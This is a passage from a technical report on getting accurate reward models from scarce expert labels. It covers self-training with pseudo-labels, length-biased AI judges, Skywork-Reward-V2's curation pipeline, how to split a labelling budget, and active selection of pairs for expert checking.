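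He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the loop to language models. They took 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, kept the labels on one sixteenth of them (43,750 pairs) and hid the other labels. They set the threshold at 0.8. They restarted each round from the original language model because training on the same pairs more than once tends to cause overfitting. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench for a model with eight billion parameters. According to He and colleagues, the Chat part of the test favours longer answers and the Chat Hard part favours shorter ones.

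| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the labels | 68.8 | 96.1 | 40.8 |
| Self-training, round 1 | 79.0 | 97.8 | 52.9 |
| Self-training, round 2 | 82.8 | 96.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-training, round 3 | 84.2 | 98.3 | 59.2 |
| 1/4 of the labels, no self-training | 83.7 | 98.0 | 59.2 |
| All the labels | 86.2 | 98.6 | 65.4 |

Self-training helped about as much here as having four times as many labels. The number of kept pseudo-labels grew from about 51,000 in the first round to 308,000 in the third. The experiment started with a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter already came close to the result with all of them, which left little room for improvement. That choice makes the method look somewhat better than a larger starting set would. The unlabelled pool also came from the same datasets as the labelled pairs, and 43,750 labels is many more than the 1,000 in the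 running example.

Length did cause trouble in the third round, when accuracy rose on Chat but fell by almost five points on Chat Hard. PairRM, a smaller existing reward model, went through the loop with no labelled pairs, and its Chat Hard accuracy dropped from 53.3% to 43.0%. Its average accuracy still rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because its accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. The safety gain is puzzling, since one would expect a model that misranks most safety pairs to mislabel similar pairs in the pool. He et al. suggest that the pool filled a gap in PairRM's earlier training.

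The paper lists as a limitation that a weak first model may produce poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors. In its one test of whether better reward models lead to better policies, they did. A small policy trained on labels from the self-trained model scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, a chatbot test graded by GPT-4, while one trained on labels from the model before self-training scored 1.76.

### Pseudo-labels for single answers and single users

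Much existing data consists of one answer per prompt, with nothing to compare it to. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label such answers good if their reward is above a cut-off and bad if it is below. They estimate the cut-off from the rewards of winners and losers in the labelled pairs, and gradually shift weight from those pairs to the pseudo-labelled answers. They train the policy directly, so the reward is implicit. With 1% of UltraFeedback's labels, their method beat strong alternatives that had 10%, although it also learned from a pool of existing answers that methods such as DPO leave unused.

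Their theorem shows that if the average scores of winners and losers are far enough apart, some cut-off will separate all the winners from all the losers with high probability. With 1,000 pairs, a 95% guarantee and equal spread in the two groups, the theorem requires the average winner to score about nine standard deviations above the average loser. No reward model for open-ended answers comes close to that, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

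A cut-off also requires rewards to be comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure. Suppose the two answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the two answers to another score 1 and 0. Both rankings are right, but with any cut-off between 1 and 100, both answers to the first prompt count as good and both answers to the second count as bad.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixes this for reward models that learn each user's taste. It adds a penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each labelled pair, which pulls both pairs in the example towards 0.5 and −0.5. For each user, it then fits a rising curve from score to the probability that an answer is a preferred one, using that user's labelled pairs. The same pool answer can therefore get a good label for one user, a bad label for another, and no label for a third whose curve gives a probability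 near one half. The method refits the curves on labelled pairs only, so pseudo-labels affect them only through the scores.

The penalty turned out to decide whether pseudo-labels helped or hurt. The table gives accuracy in percent for users who took part in the main training:

| Dataset | Labels only | Pseudo-labels, no penalty | Pseudo-labels with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, moderately different users | 70.9 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
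| HelpSteer2, very different users | 65.4 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per user | 69.5 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per user | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.9 |

Adding the penalty without pseudo-labels hardly changes accuracy on ordinary pairs, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem. For users who arrived after the main training, pseudo-labels added at most 0.6 points.

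Pseudo-labels help more when the pool resembles the labelled data. In a test with simulated users and 20% of labels flipped, they added 3.2 points when the pool's answers came from the same language models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 when they all came from other models. The gains also depend on a strong starting model. PerSPL fits a small layer on top of the fixed internal features of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on millions of pairs. Recalibrating with a rising curve keeps scores in the same order, so it cannot correct the ranking if a user's scores are too high for long answers.

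### Pseudo-labels and judges' labels

Pseudo-labels and an AI judge's labels are both cheap and machine-generated, but their errors have different sources. A pseudo-label depends on the trusted labels, the pool of unlabelled pairs and what the original language model had learned. A judge's label depends on the judge's own training, which may have given it facts the reward model lacks and biases absent from the trusted labels.

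The developer can use the trusted pairs to check an independent judge for bias, but not a reward model trained on those same pairs, so some have to be held out of training to check the reward model's pseudo-labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) warns that both kinds of pseudo-label tend to be systematically wrong, so collecting more of them will not remove the bias.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people, judges and filters together

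The largest published project of this kind, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined judges' labels with filtering by its own reward models. It started from 40 million public preference pairs, most of them with machine-written text and labels of uncertain quality. Its first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. People verify a "gold" set. They use search engines to check facts and language models to run code, but make the final decision themselves.
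2. A reward model trains on "silver" pairs, which AI judges have labelled. The gold pairs serve to test it.
3. The reward model's errors on gold pairs determine which new pairs to fetch. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.5 or less, the system fetches the eight most similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise it fetches 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three pairs at p = 0.7 and one at p = 0.9.
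4. Several AI judges label the fetched pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels, and the system combines repeated votes within each judge and then across judges.

The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's original label, the label was kept. If not, the judges decided. As a further check, a second reward model was trained only on gold pairs, and a pair was kept only if its original label matched this model's prediction and that of either the judges or the best model. This left 26 million pairs.

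Agreement is a stronger filter than confidence because the original label comes from a separate source. If two labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they are right on 94% of the pairs where they agree. If they instead have the length-biased judge's error rates but are otherwise independent, they are right on 88% of the pairs where they agree, so the filter raises overall accuracy. But it also worsens the length bias, because among agreed pairs whose shorter answer is better, they are right only 40% of the time, down from 45% for either one alone.

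The gold-only model, trained purely on human-verified pairs, guards against this. In a check on samples from the second stage, people agreed with 86% of the labels the two models kept and 92% of their reversals. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The gold-only model alone reached 84% and 88%, compared with 78% and 79% for the best model from the first stage, so most of the filter's accuracy came from the gold-only model.

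The resulting reward model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The gap was widest (86.5% against 54.0%) on pairs of a correct but plain answer and a wrong but polished one, which a length or style bias would lead a model to misjudge. An experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6%, slightly ahead of the AI judges voting together (86.0%), though the judges remained better on questions with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning with the new eight-billion-parameter model raised a Llama policy's average on four chatbot tests from 33.2 to 40.9, while an older 27-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 34.4.

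The ablations removed one ingredient at a time to find the source of the gain. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely changed the score. In a single round of the first stage, filtering new pairs with unguided AI judges added 0.1 points, while filtering them with human labels added 2.3. Showing the judges similar gold pairs improved on unguided judging by 0.9 points. The 0.1-point gain is well within the expected variation between training runs.

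A longer comparison ran all eight rounds with and without human guidance. In the second version, the reward model and the judges filtered the pairs without seeing any gold examples, which makes it close to ordinary self-training with a judge added. The average scores after the eighth round were:

| Training pairs | With human guidance | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Kept pairs only | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Kept pairs, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 83.0 | 74.5 |

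Training on the same pairs with their original labels gave 72.2, so automatic filtering helped a little, and human guidance added almost five points more. Reversing rejected labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. A model can drop doubtful labels on its own with little risk, but reversing them requires a reliable source for the opposite label.

Human labels helped more when annotators had more information and tools for checking the answers. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the starting model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they used search engines, language models and the full protocol. The three groups of pairs were not identical, and models trained on them before the experiment already differed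 by up to 0.6 points, but that is too little to explain the advantage of the full protocol.

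## How much of the budget to spend on trusted labels

Careful verification makes a trusted label more useful but also more expensive, which leaves less money for noisy labels. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between trusted and noisy labels based on their prices and error rates. In the running example, an expert label costs $5 and a judge label $0.05, so a budget of $6,000 buys 1,200 expert labels, 120,000 judge labels or some mixture.

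If the developer knew that the judge's errors were random, the judge's labels would clearly be the better buy. On near-even pairs, 100 labels from the random-error judge are about as informative as 36 expert labels, and they cost the same as one expert label. But a reward model trained on even 120,000 labels from the length-biased judge would still pick the longer answer every time. The developer needs some expert labels to find out whether the judge's errors are random or biased toward length. How many more to buy depends on how soon each kind of label stops helping.

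### Three regimes

Mallen and Belrose measured this on yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a proposed answer to a common-sense question is right. They trained Llama 3 8B first on noisy labels from a language model with half a billion parameters, then on trusted labels. They ended each stage when performance on held-back labels stopped improving, and counted those labels towards the budget. They used hypothetical prices of $1 for a trusted label and $0.10 for a noisy one. The table shows the division that gave the highest accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks. The shares of money are approximate because they are calculated from rounded shares of labels.

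| Budget | Noisy share of labels | Noisy share of money | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

With $65, a developer can afford 65 trusted labels or 650 noisy ones. Sixty-five examples are too few to teach the task, but 650 noisy ones still improve the model, so all the money should go to noisy labels. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. With $257, the developer can buy enough noisy labels that more would hardly help, and about half the money is better spent on trusted labels. This is the mixed regime. With $4,097, the developer can buy enough trusted labels to complete the training without noisy ones. This is the quality-dominant regime.

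The boundary between the last two regimes is blurred. At $1,025, two variants of the method did best with 90% noisy labels, and both reached 82% accuracy, the same as the plain method with 30% noisy labels. Noisy labels took up about half the budget for the variants and a twenty-fifth for the plain method, so the exact division of spending may not matter much in this range.

The price of noisy labels also had a limited effect. In one variant, cutting it from $0.10 to $0.01 per label raised accuracy from 69% to 75% on a $65 budget, but made no difference on budgets of $257 or more, because the model had already learned what it could from noisy labels.

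Another variant, uncertainty sampling, used the trusted labels on the examples where the model's prediction after the noisy stage was closest to 50%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at $257 and stayed the same at the other budgets. The evidence for this gain is weak because results varied by one or two points between runs. The expert also has to wait until the noisy stage is over to start labelling. Putting two labelled examples in each prompt helped more at $65, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%, even though both labels were noisy.

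The budgets leave out the cost of the true labels used to train the small labelling model. Mallen and Belrose used 8,000, which at $1 each would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. A developer who uses an existing AI judge avoids this cost, but that judge has not learned the task from true labels, and its errors may be more systematic.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 256 to 1,024 trusted labels brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but did not reliably do so in the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, although OpenAI's earlier training may have made this exam especially easy for it. Mallen and Belrose's explanation is that pre-training has already taught a large model most of the answers, and fine-tuning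 mainly teaches it to report them.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend holds, today's stronger models would leave the mixed regime at smaller budgets. Only part of this applies to reward models, because a language model may already be able to predict whether a program runs, but it needs some of a particular expert's labels to learn how much that expert values brevity.

### Later tests on preference data

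Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on reward models. The closest test is *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies with DPO and compared human preference pairs with synthetic ones. For the synthetic pairs, one language model wrote the conversations and another judged the answers. Human pairs cost an estimated $1.30 each, while synthetic pairs cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

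Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, the win rate levelled off or fell. Human data from HelpSteer3 barely helped up to $1,000, but with $13,000 of it, two of the three models did better than with any amount of synthetic data. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. The win rate of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

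These results fit the idea that cheap data works better on small budgets and that its benefit then levels off. But they showed no sign of a mixed regime, in which combining the two sources works best. When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, mixtures did no better on average than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

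The comparison is weaker evidence about label quality than it seems. Before DPO, each model was trained to imitate the winning answers in its data, so the results also depend on who wrote those answers. The synthetic answers came from a model already trained as an assistant. The human labels were ordinary annotations and forum votes, which a developer might well class as noisy. Training on one set of Reddit votes left all three models worse than before. Banerjee and colleagues combined the two sources in a single training run and did not test training on the better labels last.

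Two classification studies differ on whether more labels can make up for lower label quality. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), models trained on 1,497 human labels scored about three points higher than models trained on the same number of AI labels. Using 7.6 times as many AI labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which covers hate speech on TikTok, labels from the better AI annotator worked as well as the same number of human labels. With 6.5 times as many AI labels, three of four models did better than with the human labels, at a tenth of the cost. More labels reduce the effect of random errors, so the remaining gap for the tweets suggests that the AI labels also had systematic errors.

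For reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that a developer with $50,000 buy 50,000 human-verified pairs at $0.50 each and 500,000 pairs at $0.05 each from AI judges guided by the human labels. It also recommends several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each, but the first two purchases already use up the budget. In the project itself, annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model. The project did not compare different splits of a fixed budget, so spending half on human labels is plausible but has not been shown to be optimal.

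The benefit of WorldPM's forum votes also shrank as the second dataset grew, much as the three regimes would predict.

### A rule from the error bound

The error bound for debiased DPO leads to a rough formula for dividing the money. If the expert labels a random sample of the pool, the bound is proportional to

√(1/N) + √(ν/n)

where N is the number of noisy labels, n the number of trusted ones and ν the rate at which they disagree. Let c_N and c_T be the prices of a noisy and a trusted label. At the best division, an extra dollar lowers the bound by the same amount whichever kind of label it buys:

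1 / (2 × c_N × N^(3/2)) = √ν / (2 × c_T × n^(3/2))

Rearranging gives the ratio of trusted to noisy labels, and multiplying that by c_T/c_N gives the ratio of the money spent on them:

n/N = ν^(1/3) × (c_N/c_T)^(2/3)

trusted spending / noisy spending = (ν × c_T/c_N)^(1/3)

The rule is this report's own calculation and does not come from Xia and colleagues. It treats an upper bound as the actual error and assumes that both terms have the same constant in front.

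In the running example, ν is 0.2 and the price ratio is 100, so the developer should spend $2.71 (the cube root of 20) on the expert for every dollar spent on the judge. A budget of $6,000 then buys about 877 trusted labels and 32,300 noisy ones.

The table compares this division with others that cost the same. The last column is for a simpler task, estimating how often the longer answer is better. It uses the exact formula from earlier to show how many expert labels alone would match the precision of each division, assuming the length-biased judge and a tuned correction. Both columns ignore the cost of having the judge also label the expert's pairs, which is at most $60.

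| Share spent on the expert | Trusted labels | Noisy labels | Bound, compared with its minimum | Equivalent expert labels for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 90,000 | +41% | 393 |
| 50% | 600 | 60,000 | +8% | 785 |
| 73% | 877 | 32,300 | minimum | 1,142 |
| 83% | 1,000 | 20,000 | +3% | 1,293 |
| 90% | 1,080 | 12,000 | +10% | 1,382 |
| 95% | 1,140 | 6,000 | +27% | 1,425 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 0 | not defined | 1,200 |

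For estimating an average, the split that minimises the bound is worse than buying only expert labels, and the best split spends about 95% of the budget on the expert. Minimising the bound puts more money into noisy labels because the bound overstates how much a judge with a 20% disagreement rate can help. But a reward model has far more to learn than one average, and many noisy pairs can teach it features that 1,000 expert pairs can't, so its best split could spend either more or less on the expert than the one that minimises the bound. In both calculations, most of the money should go to the expert at these prices, and the original plan of 1,000 trusted and 20,000 noisy labels is reasonable.

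Oddly, the rule gives noisy labels a smaller share of the budget as they get cheaper, although their number rises. At the upper end of Lambert's 2026 prices, $10 for a human label and one cent for an AI label, the rule would put 85% of the budget into trusted labels if ν stayed at 0.2. The rule also fails for very bad judges. A judge that labelled at random would have a disagreement rate of 0.5, and in the running example the rule would still spend 21% of the budget on its worthless labels.

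It is also unclear which ν to use, because the proof assumes a limit on the disagreement rate for every kind of pair, not only on average. The length-biased judge's highest rate is 0.55, on pairs whose shorter answer is better. Setting ν to 0.55 gives about 950 trusted labels and 25,000 noisy ones.

The rule gives the same shares at every budget, but in Mallen and Belrose's experiments the best share to spend on noisy labels fell from 100% to zero as the budget grew. The bound applies to a method that corrects the judge's bias, so both of its terms keep shrinking as more is spent. Two-stage training doesn't correct that bias, and the noisy stage eventually stops helping. The theory also assumes large samples, and a correction based on 17 or 65 trusted labels would be too noisy to rely on.

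To use any such rule, the developer has to know how often the judge is wrong, and measuring that requires trusted labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) raises this problem for surveys that combine human and AI answers. A pilot study uses part of the budget, and a small one may give unreliable estimates. The paper instead updates the allocation as human labels arrive. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), which divides a budget between two types of human judgement, uses a small initial labelled set to choose the allocation.

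In the running example, a small pilot would be enough to set the expert's share of the budget. With 100 expert labels, the estimate of ν has a standard error of 0.04. If the estimate is off by two standard errors, the recommended share is between 70% and 75%, compared with 73% if the estimate is correct. The developer can then use the pilot labels for training. But the pilot would include only about 30 pairs whose shorter answer is better, too few to measure the bias on those pairs accurately.

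### Training, tuning and testing

The developer has to keep some trusted labels out of training. They need some of these to tune the procedure, for instance to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop, and others to test the finished model.

Tuning usually involves only a few choices, so a few hundred trusted labels may be enough. The weighting experiments on Arena votes needed only 250 trusted pairs to set the weights, and CleanRM's gains from extra trusted labels levelled off early on one dataset. Extra trusted labels can therefore stop helping methods that use them only for estimation or tuning, and the surplus should be used for training.

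Testing takes more labels than people often expect. If a reward model is 80% accurate, 200 test pairs measure its accuracy with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. For the roughly 60 of those pairs whose shorter answer is better, the standard error is 5.2 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is somewhat easier. If the two models disagree on 10% of pairs, 200 test pairs measure the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of 2.2 points. The developer would need about 440 pairs to distinguish a three-point improvement from chance at two standard errors.

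Those pairs can't be used for training. Holding back 200 of 1,000 trusted labels raises the trusted term in the error bound by 12%, and holding back 440 raises it by 34%. With only 1,000 trusted labels, it makes sense to use the test only to detect large failures, such as a strong length bias, and to accept that small improvements will go undetected.

Some warning signs don't require trusted labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that the share of a policy's answers that stopped mid-sentence tended to rise when training on synthetic data went on too long. When one model's budget reached $1,000, that share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% and its win rate fell from 88% to 79%. They recommend running a full test when the share rises sharply, but warn that a steady share doesn't show that further training is safe.

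### The validation-set objection

Many methods for learning from noisy labels depend on trusted labels for tuning. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weaker Than You Think* that those trusted labels would be more useful as training data. They tested five methods on eight English language tasks, where the noisy labels came mostly from simple rules such as keyword matches. The methods included Ren and colleagues' example weighting and COSINE, an elaborate form of self-training.

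The argument has four steps:

1. Without trusted labels for tuning, none of the methods clearly beat the noisy labels they had learned from. Tuning on noisy labels worked no better than choosing the settings at random.
2. With trusted labels for tuning, the methods did beat the noisy labels, but about 30 trusted examples per class brought most of the benefit.
3. Fine-tuning a language model directly on the same trusted labels, with no noisy data at all, usually beat COSINE once there were 10 to 20 per class. Labelling names in text sometimes took several hundred trusted sentences.
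4. When each method could also fine-tune on the trusted labels at the end, the differences between methods mostly disappeared. Ordinary training on the noisy labels followed by fine-tuning on the trusted ones did about as well as the more complicated methods, even with five trusted examples per class.

With 50 trusted examples per class, the noisy-label stage added less than one percentage point on six of the eight tasks. Zhu and colleagues note that writing labelling rules also takes expert time, so noisy labels may not be cheaper.

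Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the tasks were too easy. They reproduced the result on the older tasks, where fewer than 200 trusted labels matched the noisy data on four of the six. They then chose harder tasks and wrote the labelling rules more carefully. Matching the noisy data now took more than 1,000 trusted labels for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories. Using all 200 available trusted labels to find unfair terms in online contracts still left a gap of five points.

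The two papers' findings agree more than their titles suggest. A thousand labels spread over 77 types is only about 13 per type, which is in the range where Zhu and colleagues found that direct training catches up. In the reply, the method that does best with noisy data is often the simple one from the original paper, which trains on noisy labels and then on trusted ones.

Neither count applies to preference data. A preference label has only two possible values, so ten examples per class would mean 20 pairs, too few to expect a reward model to learn what makes a good answer. AI judges also make different errors than keyword rules do. In WorldPM, noisy forum votes still added 3.3 points when the second stage used 7,000 expert pairs, so the finding that noisy labels add almost nothing does not hold there.

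The objection does apply to how researchers test these methods. Neither the tests of debiased DPO by Xia and colleagues nor the main comparison for CleanRM includes training on the trusted labels alone. To find out whether the noisy labels are worth buying, a developer can do two extra training runs, one on the trusted labels alone and one on the noisy labels followed by the trusted ones. Each run should use as many trusted labels in total as the more complicated method, including those used for tuning.

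## Which items should get trusted labels

So far the expert has labelled pairs picked at random. In the running example, about 800 of the expert's 1,000 labels only confirm the judge's verdict. A developer who could guess which pairs the judge gets wrong might send those to the expert instead and get more out of the same $5,000.

One guess relies on model uncertainty: the expert gets the pairs on which a model's prediction is closest to 50%, as in Mallen and Belrose's uncertainty sampling. Another relies on disagreement, so the expert gets the pairs on which a reward model contradicts the noisy label. A more general approach is to estimate how likely each noisy label is to be wrong and divide by the price of checking it. (The retrieval step in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which fetched more pairs like those its reward model got wrong, is a relative of these methods.)

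If trusted labels are used only to replace wrong ones, the expert should check the pairs with the highest flip rate per dollar. A different rule applies if they are also used to measure the judge's errors so that the developer can correct the labels nobody checked.

### A rule for measuring errors

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend the subtraction of measured bias to pairs with unequal chances of reaching the expert. Let π be a pair's chance, and let ξ be 1 if the expert labels the pair and 0 if not. To estimate an average, such as the share of pairs whose longer answer is better, they compute

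average over all pairs of [judge's label + (ξ/π) × (expert's label − judge's label)]

If the expert labels a pair that had a 5% chance of being chosen, that pair counts twenty times. The weight ξ/π averages one, so the estimate is right on average as long as every pair has some chance of being chosen. If every pair has the same chance, this is the plain correction.

The chances do affect precision. The variance of the estimate is

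(1/number of pairs) × [variance of the expert's labels + average of e × (1/π − 1)]

where e is the expected squared error of the judge's label on a pair. A yes-or-no label is off by either 0 or 1, so e is just the flip rate. The best chances follow from this formula:

1. Only the average of e/π depends on the choice of π, so that is the quantity to minimise.
2. Raising π slightly on one pair lowers e/π at the rate e/π². It also costs money, in proportion to c, the price of an expert label on that pair.
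3. At the best division, the last dollar buys the same reduction on every pair, so e/(π²c) is the same for all of them.
4. Therefore π is proportional to √e/√c. Where this would exceed one, the expert always labels the pair.

The square root of e is the typical size of the judge's error. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same derivation for a single price per label.

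Suppose a judge is wrong on 4% of everyday questions and 36% of technical ones, with half the pool in each group. Its overall flip rate is again 20%. The square roots of the two error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so a technical pair should have three times an everyday pair's chance of being labeled, even though the judge is wrong nine times as often on technical pairs. With 1,000 labels, the expert checks 750 technical pairs and 250 everyday ones, which measures the judge's bias about as precisely as 1,250 random labels would. But if a technical pair costs $9 to check and an everyday one costs $1, the adjustments for error and price cancel, and random choice is best.

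For a reward model, the error that matters is the error in the gradient. Zrnic and Candès show that for logistic regression, a pair's chance of getting a trusted label should also rise with how strongly its features affect the estimate of the parameter the developer is interested in.

### What goes wrong without the weights

Labels from selected pairs are not a fair sample, and *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) notes that an estimate based on them alone is biased. The length-biased judge shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose the developer finds verdicts for the shorter answer suspicious and spends half the expert's labels on them, although they make up only 17% of all verdicts. The expected results are:

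| Judge's verdict | Pairs in the pool | Expert labels | Errors found | Pairs each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better | 17,430 | 500 | 99 | 34.9 |
| Shorter answer better | 3,570 | 500 | 103 | 7.1 |

Without weights, the errors in the two directions almost cancel, so the judge appears to have no length bias, and subtracting the measured gap leaves its 83% nearly unchanged. With weights, the gap is (99 × 34.9 − 103 × 7.1)/21,000, or 0.13, and subtracting it gives the true share of 70%.

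The weights remove the bias, but they don't make a poor selection of items efficient. According to the variance formula, these 1,000 labels are only as precise as about 700 random ones, because the developer took labels away from the verdicts where they were most needed.

Sargent and colleagues point out that ignoring unequal selection can produce the wrong ranking of chatbots, even with unlimited comparisons, when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit people's preferences exactly. In training, however, an unweighted fit converges to the right scores if the reward model can represent the true preference on every pair and the selection used only the prompts and answers. A developer with 1,000 labels can't count on either the model or the sample being good enough for that.

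### When selection beats chance

According to *Adaptive Sampling of Costly Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026), the saving from selecting which items get trusted labels, rather than picking them at random, depends only on how much the typical size of the judge's error varies between items. If the judge is equally unreliable on every item, random choice works just as well.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Arena prompts. Both labellers were models. The cheap one was a small fine-tuned model, and the expensive one was the majority of ten verdicts from a larger model. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, active selection needed about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would have required. Most of this saving came from combining the two labellers,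 and choosing the items at random did nearly as well. Selection helped much more when the researchers kept only the quarter of pairs with the highest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the lowest. An ideal rule based on the true errors would often have done far better than the one based on estimates, so the weak point was the estimate of uncertainty.

A bad estimate can make selection worse than random selection. If the model is confident on a pair where the judge is wrong, the probability π of requesting a trusted label is tiny. The pair is rarely labeled, and when it is, its label gets an enormous weight. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows this on a survey about a presidential candidate. With a model trained on little data, active selection was less precise than random selection and varied much more from run to run.

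They blend the selection rule with random choice and tune the blend to minimise the estimated variance. In large samples this is never worse than random choice, provided that the developer can estimate the best blend. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) stabilises the rule differently, by making π a smooth function of estimated uncertainty instead of setting it separately for every item. The developer also has to find out where the judge errs. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025) starts with a small pilot sample, which can be random, and adjusts the selection probabilities in later waves.

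### The strategies on the length-biased judge

The length-biased judge is wrong on 19.9% of the pairs where it picks the longer answer and 20.6% of those where it picks the shorter. Its verdicts are therefore almost useless for predicting where it fails, and using them to set each pair's chance of getting a trusted label saves less than 0.01%. Even a developer who knows about the length bias can't target the errors this way, because they occur where the shorter answer is better, which the expert has to determine.

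The table compares other ways of choosing 1,000 pairs from the 21,000. "Ideal model" means the ideal reward model trained on the judge's labels. It gives the longer answer a 95% chance of winning when that answer is better and a 55% chance when it is worse. The independent signal picks the better answer on 80% of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to length or the judge's errors. The last column gives the number of random labels that would measure the judge's bias equally well.

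| How the developer chooses pairs | Errors found | Errors that favour the longer answer | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 165 | 1,000 |
| Uncertainty of a model that has learned only length | 200 | 165 | 1,000 |
| Uncertainty of the ideal model | 447 | 437 | 1,103 |
| Only pairs where the ideal model contradicts the judge | 206 | 0 | no valid correction |
| Expected error, estimated from the independent signal | 314 | 259 | 1,307 |
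| Expected error, known exactly | 344 | 323 | 1,392 |

The model that has learned only length is equally confident on every pair, so its uncertainty can't be used to choose which pairs to label. Choosing pairs by the ideal model's uncertainty finds the most errors, which is useful for replacing labels, but it adds only 10% to the precision of the measurement because it selects too few of the other pairs. It is also least needed with such a model, because the fine-tuning calculation showed that about 50 random trusted labels are enough to correct a model that can already tell the two kinds of pair apart.

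Choosing pairs by disagreement fails if the reward model learned from the judge. The ideal model contradicts the judge only when the judge picked the shorter answer, so the expert never sees an error caused by the length bias. The independent signal's errors have a different source than the judge's. The judge is wrong on half of the pairs where the two disagree and on 6% of those where they agree. A second judge from another developer, or a program that checks the answers, is therefore a better guide to the judge's errors than a reward model trained on the judge's labels.

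Uncertainty sampling works worst when the noisy labels are consistently wrong, because the model learns the errors with confidence. In the fine-tuning example, medical questions make up 1% of the pool. If the judge gets 95% of them wrong, an ideal model trained on its labels will be 95% sure of the wrong answers. Sampling by that model's uncertainty would send only about three medical pairs to the expert, compared with about ten under random choice.

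### RLTHF: flip the worst labels and check the next

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, apply disagreement to preference data on a large scale:

1. A language model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the system computes the margin, which is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser, and sorts the pairs by it.
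3. The sorted margins form a falling curve with two sharp bends. Pairs before the first bend, the "elbow", have large positive margins, and the system trusts their labels. Pairs after the second, the "knee", are likely to include many errors.
4. If the margin at the elbow is m, the system automatically flips every label whose margin is below −m.
5. People check the pairs that come next, starting from −m.
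6. A new reward model trains on the checked pairs, each repeated four times, and on the AI-labelled pairs that are safely above the knee. The process then repeats from the sorting step.

To save labels, the system runs this loop on a random quarter of the dataset and has the final reward model label the rest. On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had checked the equivalent of 6% of the dataset. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had checked the equivalent of 7%. Policies trained on the resulting labels beat the starting model in 58.1% and 62.3% of comparisons, respectively, slightly more often than policies trained on the full "human" labels (55.7% and 60.2%).

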